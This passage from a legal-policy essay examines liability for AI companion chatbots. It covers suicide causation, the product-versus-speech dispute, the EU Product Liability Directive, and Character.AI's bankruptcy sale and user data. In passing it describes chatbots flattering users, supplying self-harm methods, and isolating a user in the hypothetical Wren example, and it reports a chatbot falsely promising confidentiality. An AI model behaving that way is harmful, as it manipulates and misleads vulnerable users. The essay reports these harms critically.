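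Claimants can add evidence about the particular person, such as the transcript, which may be very strong. A chatbot that supplies a method the user had not considered is easier to blame than one that is merely too agreeable. Replaying the conversation with the flattery removed could also help by showing what the model would have written, but it cannot show what the user would have done.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which can break the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide or caused the mental state behind it. OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant here, but it could also work against the company, because a persona that agrees with everything is most likely to harm someone already in danger. Since January 2026, California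 law has also barred companies from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still argue that it did not cause the harm.

### Products and speech

If a chatbot is a product, its maker may be liable for a defective design even if the maker took reasonable care. Companies often reply that a chatbot is a service, or that claimants are objecting to its words. In Garcia's case, the judge treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects in the app, and not from ideas or expressions within it.

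A persona can involve both expression and design. Wren's statement that Ruth is jealous is an expression. A memory system that brings up the quarrel every night, or training that rewards long conversations, looks more like a design. Swap tests, in which engineers change one feature and leave everything else alone, could help a court. If the harm disappears, the changed feature is a plausible defect. The result is less clear for Wren, where the feature is a line of text that a user wrote.

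Some lawyers think the First Amendment should protect even these design choices. *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (Barthold, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set a model's objectives. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, has also raised First Amendment concerns about New York's S9051B.

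The right to receive ideas is the stronger of the two arguments, because many adults value what their companions write. But that right doesn't rule out liability for words, since American courts already award damages for defamation and fraud. The editorial argument could backfire, because a company that calls a persona's character its own editorial choice will find it harder to claim, as Character.AI did about Emilie, that the characters belong to its users.

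Lawmakers can settle part of this by statute. A New Jersey bill proposes strict liability, so claimants wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless. This would help families who can't find out what the company's engineers knew. But they would normally still have to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and a state legislature can't override the First Amendment.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

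European claimants will have some of these advantages from 9 December 2026, when the EU's new Product Liability Directive starts to apply. The directive defines software as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not carelessness. Injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so diagnosed depression could count, but an evening of distress would not.

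The rules on evidence may help most. Suppose Dana became clinically depressed and sued Wren's platform in an EU country. She would first need enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as her chats and a doctor's letter. The court could then order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, which might include Wren's description, internal test results and earlier complaints, while protecting trade secrets. If the platform refused, the court would presume that the product was defective. The court could also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused her depression, if technical complexity made this excessively difficult to prove and Dana had shown that it was likely.

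The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December. Older products remain under the previous rules, although one that is substantially modified later may count as new. The directive's introductory text also says that information is not a product, which raises a version of the American dispute about words. Wren's platform could argue that the software worked properly and that Dana is complaining about content.

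Claims under the directive can lead only to compensation. To stop Wren from isolating other people, Dana would need a regulator, or a consumer organisation that can seek an injunction under separate EU rules on collective actions.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the reorganisation of its debts or the sale of its business. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month (Faisal, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy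 Auction*, 2026). It still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform.

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court that any sale had to address safety and privacy. They were worried because Character.AI's restrictions on minors' chats were voluntary and incomplete, and a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

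The possible sale of users' chats was another concern. In its privacy policy, the company told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous" about selling chat histories (Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). A Character.AI chatbot had described itself as a "safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without the user's permission, a promise the company's own policy did not support.

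The Trustee and the states asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The court later ordered the appointment, and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a data privacy specialist. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) describes her as a court-appointed monitor who can review any sale involving chats, AI assets or the running of the platform. She advises on the privacy consequences of a sale but can't veto it. Nobody has an equivalent role for the characters' behaviour.

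The states had also set nine conditions for a sale. The company's draft contract of early November included none of them (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). On 14 November the company chose an opening bidder for the platform, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities. The judge accepted it on condition that the company reveal who was behind the bidder. It was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

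The contract signed on 16 November strongly favoured the buyer. As Rijo (2026) describes in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract required a court order that let users' chats move without new consent, found the buyer not liable for earlier "user interactions" and imposed no duties that the buyer had not accepted. Character.AI's promises about consent, age checks and minors expired when the sale closed.

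By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. It covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The data included IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The deal would not have required the buyer to honour requests to delete data (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). The states also argued that the platform could not be sold without the safeguards that consumer protection and companion chatbot laws require (Hong, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, 2026).

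Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with $24.7 million in cash. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai valued the bid at more than $32 million, including other consideration. Smirks and Pangs gets the brand, the apps, the AI models, and adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories. Disney gets a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology, plus certain legal claims, for $20 million. The licence doesn't cover user data or finished models. The judge is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete them around the end of the month.

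The states' objections seem to have had some effect, because the company now says that no under-18 accounts or their data will go to the buyer. This exclusion may still miss children who gave a false age when they registered and users who wrote their chats at 16 but are adults now. The states had asked for protection based on the user's age at the time of the chat, which would cover the second group. Jones adds that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them, and wants the court to pause the sale of the models as well.

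According to the announcement, Smirks and Pangs is also committed to maintaining Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. A user would probably find that commitment hard to enforce unless the judge writes it into the sale order.

### What insolvency does to a claim

When a company files for bankruptcy, US law automatically pauses most lawsuits against it. A family already suing the company has to file a claim in the bankruptcy and wait. An exception lets states keep enforcing public safety and consumer laws, so Kentucky could still seek an injunction, but it could not collect a penalty outside the bankruptcy.

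According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims. People with claims from before the sale must then seek payment from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The two winning bids bring in $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's reported debts even before it pays the lawyers and advisers on the case. Secured lenders are paid before injured people, who usually have no collateral. If $20 million remained for $80 million of unsecured claims, each creditor would receive 25 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $4 million claim would get $1 million.

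The bankruptcy process works badly for people harmed slowly, like Dana. Creditors have to file by a deadline, and she might not realise until a year later that a companion had damaged her life. Courts sometimes make exceptions. General Motors sold its business free and clear of existing claims in 2009, but a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the sale order could not block claims over faulty ignition switches by people who had not received proper notice. A former Character.AI user might rely on that decision, but would have to pay to argue the case.

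If a company goes bankrupt, claimants do better if someone else is also liable. Garcia sued Google as well as Character.AI, and the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names Character.AI's two founders as defendants. Bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits, but generally only those against the bankrupt company. In its 2024 Purdue Pharma decision, which involved an opioid maker, the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy plan cannot release people who are not bankrupt from liability unless the claimants consent.

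### What happens to injunctions and personas

An injunction normally binds the company it names, its staff and anyone who helps them evade it. It can sometimes bind a successor, but a buyer who bought the assets free and clear will dispute that. Promises in a settlement are weaker, because a bankrupt company can often stop performing a contract, which leaves the other side with one more claim for money. A family that gave up part of its damages in return for a promise about the chatbot's behaviour could lose both the money and the promise.

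Duties in a statute last longer. SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California, so Smirks and Pangs would have to comply from its first day, whatever the sale order says about the past. Its duties would include maintaining a crisis protocol and reminding children to take breaks. But SB 243 doesn't ban open-ended chats with minors, so the buyer could restore them without breaking that act. The attorneys general were right that the company's own ban on these chats was its most important safeguard and its least secure one.

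The characters can easily outlast the company. Suppose the platform that hosts Wren goes bankrupt a month after its reviewer removed the harmful line, and a buyer acquires every saved version of Wren. If the correction was only a decision by the old management, the new owner can put the line back, perhaps because the earlier Wren kept users talking longer. Ruth would have to complain again, to people who may never have seen the first investigation. A sale should therefore include the complaint records and test results, even where the buyer takes no responsibility for past harm.

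A sale is much better than a closure for users who are attached to their companions. Character.AI's users should be able to keep their characters and chats, whereas Soulmate's users had about a week to say goodbye. But a bankrupt company has to put its creditors first. If nobody had bid for Character.AI, its managers would have had little reason to keep paying for computing power while users prepared for the closure.

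### Insurance, compensation funds and terms that bind a buyer

Liability insurance can pay injured people even when the company has no money left, and an insurer has a reason to check a companion's safety before setting the premium. States already require drivers to carry it, and could require the same of companion platforms above a certain size. The main difficulty is finding coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a company that knowingly rewarded manipulation might be uninsured.

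A compensation fund avoids the need to find a willing insurer. The EU directive allows member states to set up funds for people who can't recover compensation because the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. The United States has funded compensation for vaccine injuries since 1988 through a small tax on each dose. A levy of $1 a year for each of Character.AI's 12 million monthly users would raise $12 million a year, enough for twelve awards of $1 million. But a flat levy would charge careful and reckless companies the same rate, so the levy should rise with a platform's failure rate, which regulators could measure with the tests they use to check repairs.

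Changing a persona requires sale terms that bind the buyer, since neither insurance nor a fund would do it. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, states first demanded that each customer expressly consent to the sale of their genetic data. The company called this impractical with 13 million customers. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, several states then agreed not to oppose the sale in return for safeguards, including a perpetual right for customers to have their data deleted. Judge Shannon could approve the Character.AI sale on similar terms, add the restriction on minors' chats and allow the states to enforce it.

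Such conditions may lower the price, and creditors, who can include injured families, would bear the loss. The auction gives a rough idea of its size. A backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, offered $22.5 million in cash, $2.2 million less than the winner. If Smirks and Pangs withdrew over a safety condition and Immersive accepted it, creditors would lose about 9% of the cash for the platform. If Immersive also refused, creditors could lose far more, and users might lose the service.

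This is a good reason to settle the conditions before the bidding starts. A statute could require anyone who buys a companion platform to keep its existing safeguards for minors until independent tests show that a change is safe. Bidders would then know the cost in advance, and a judge would not have to weigh children's safety against a bid already made.
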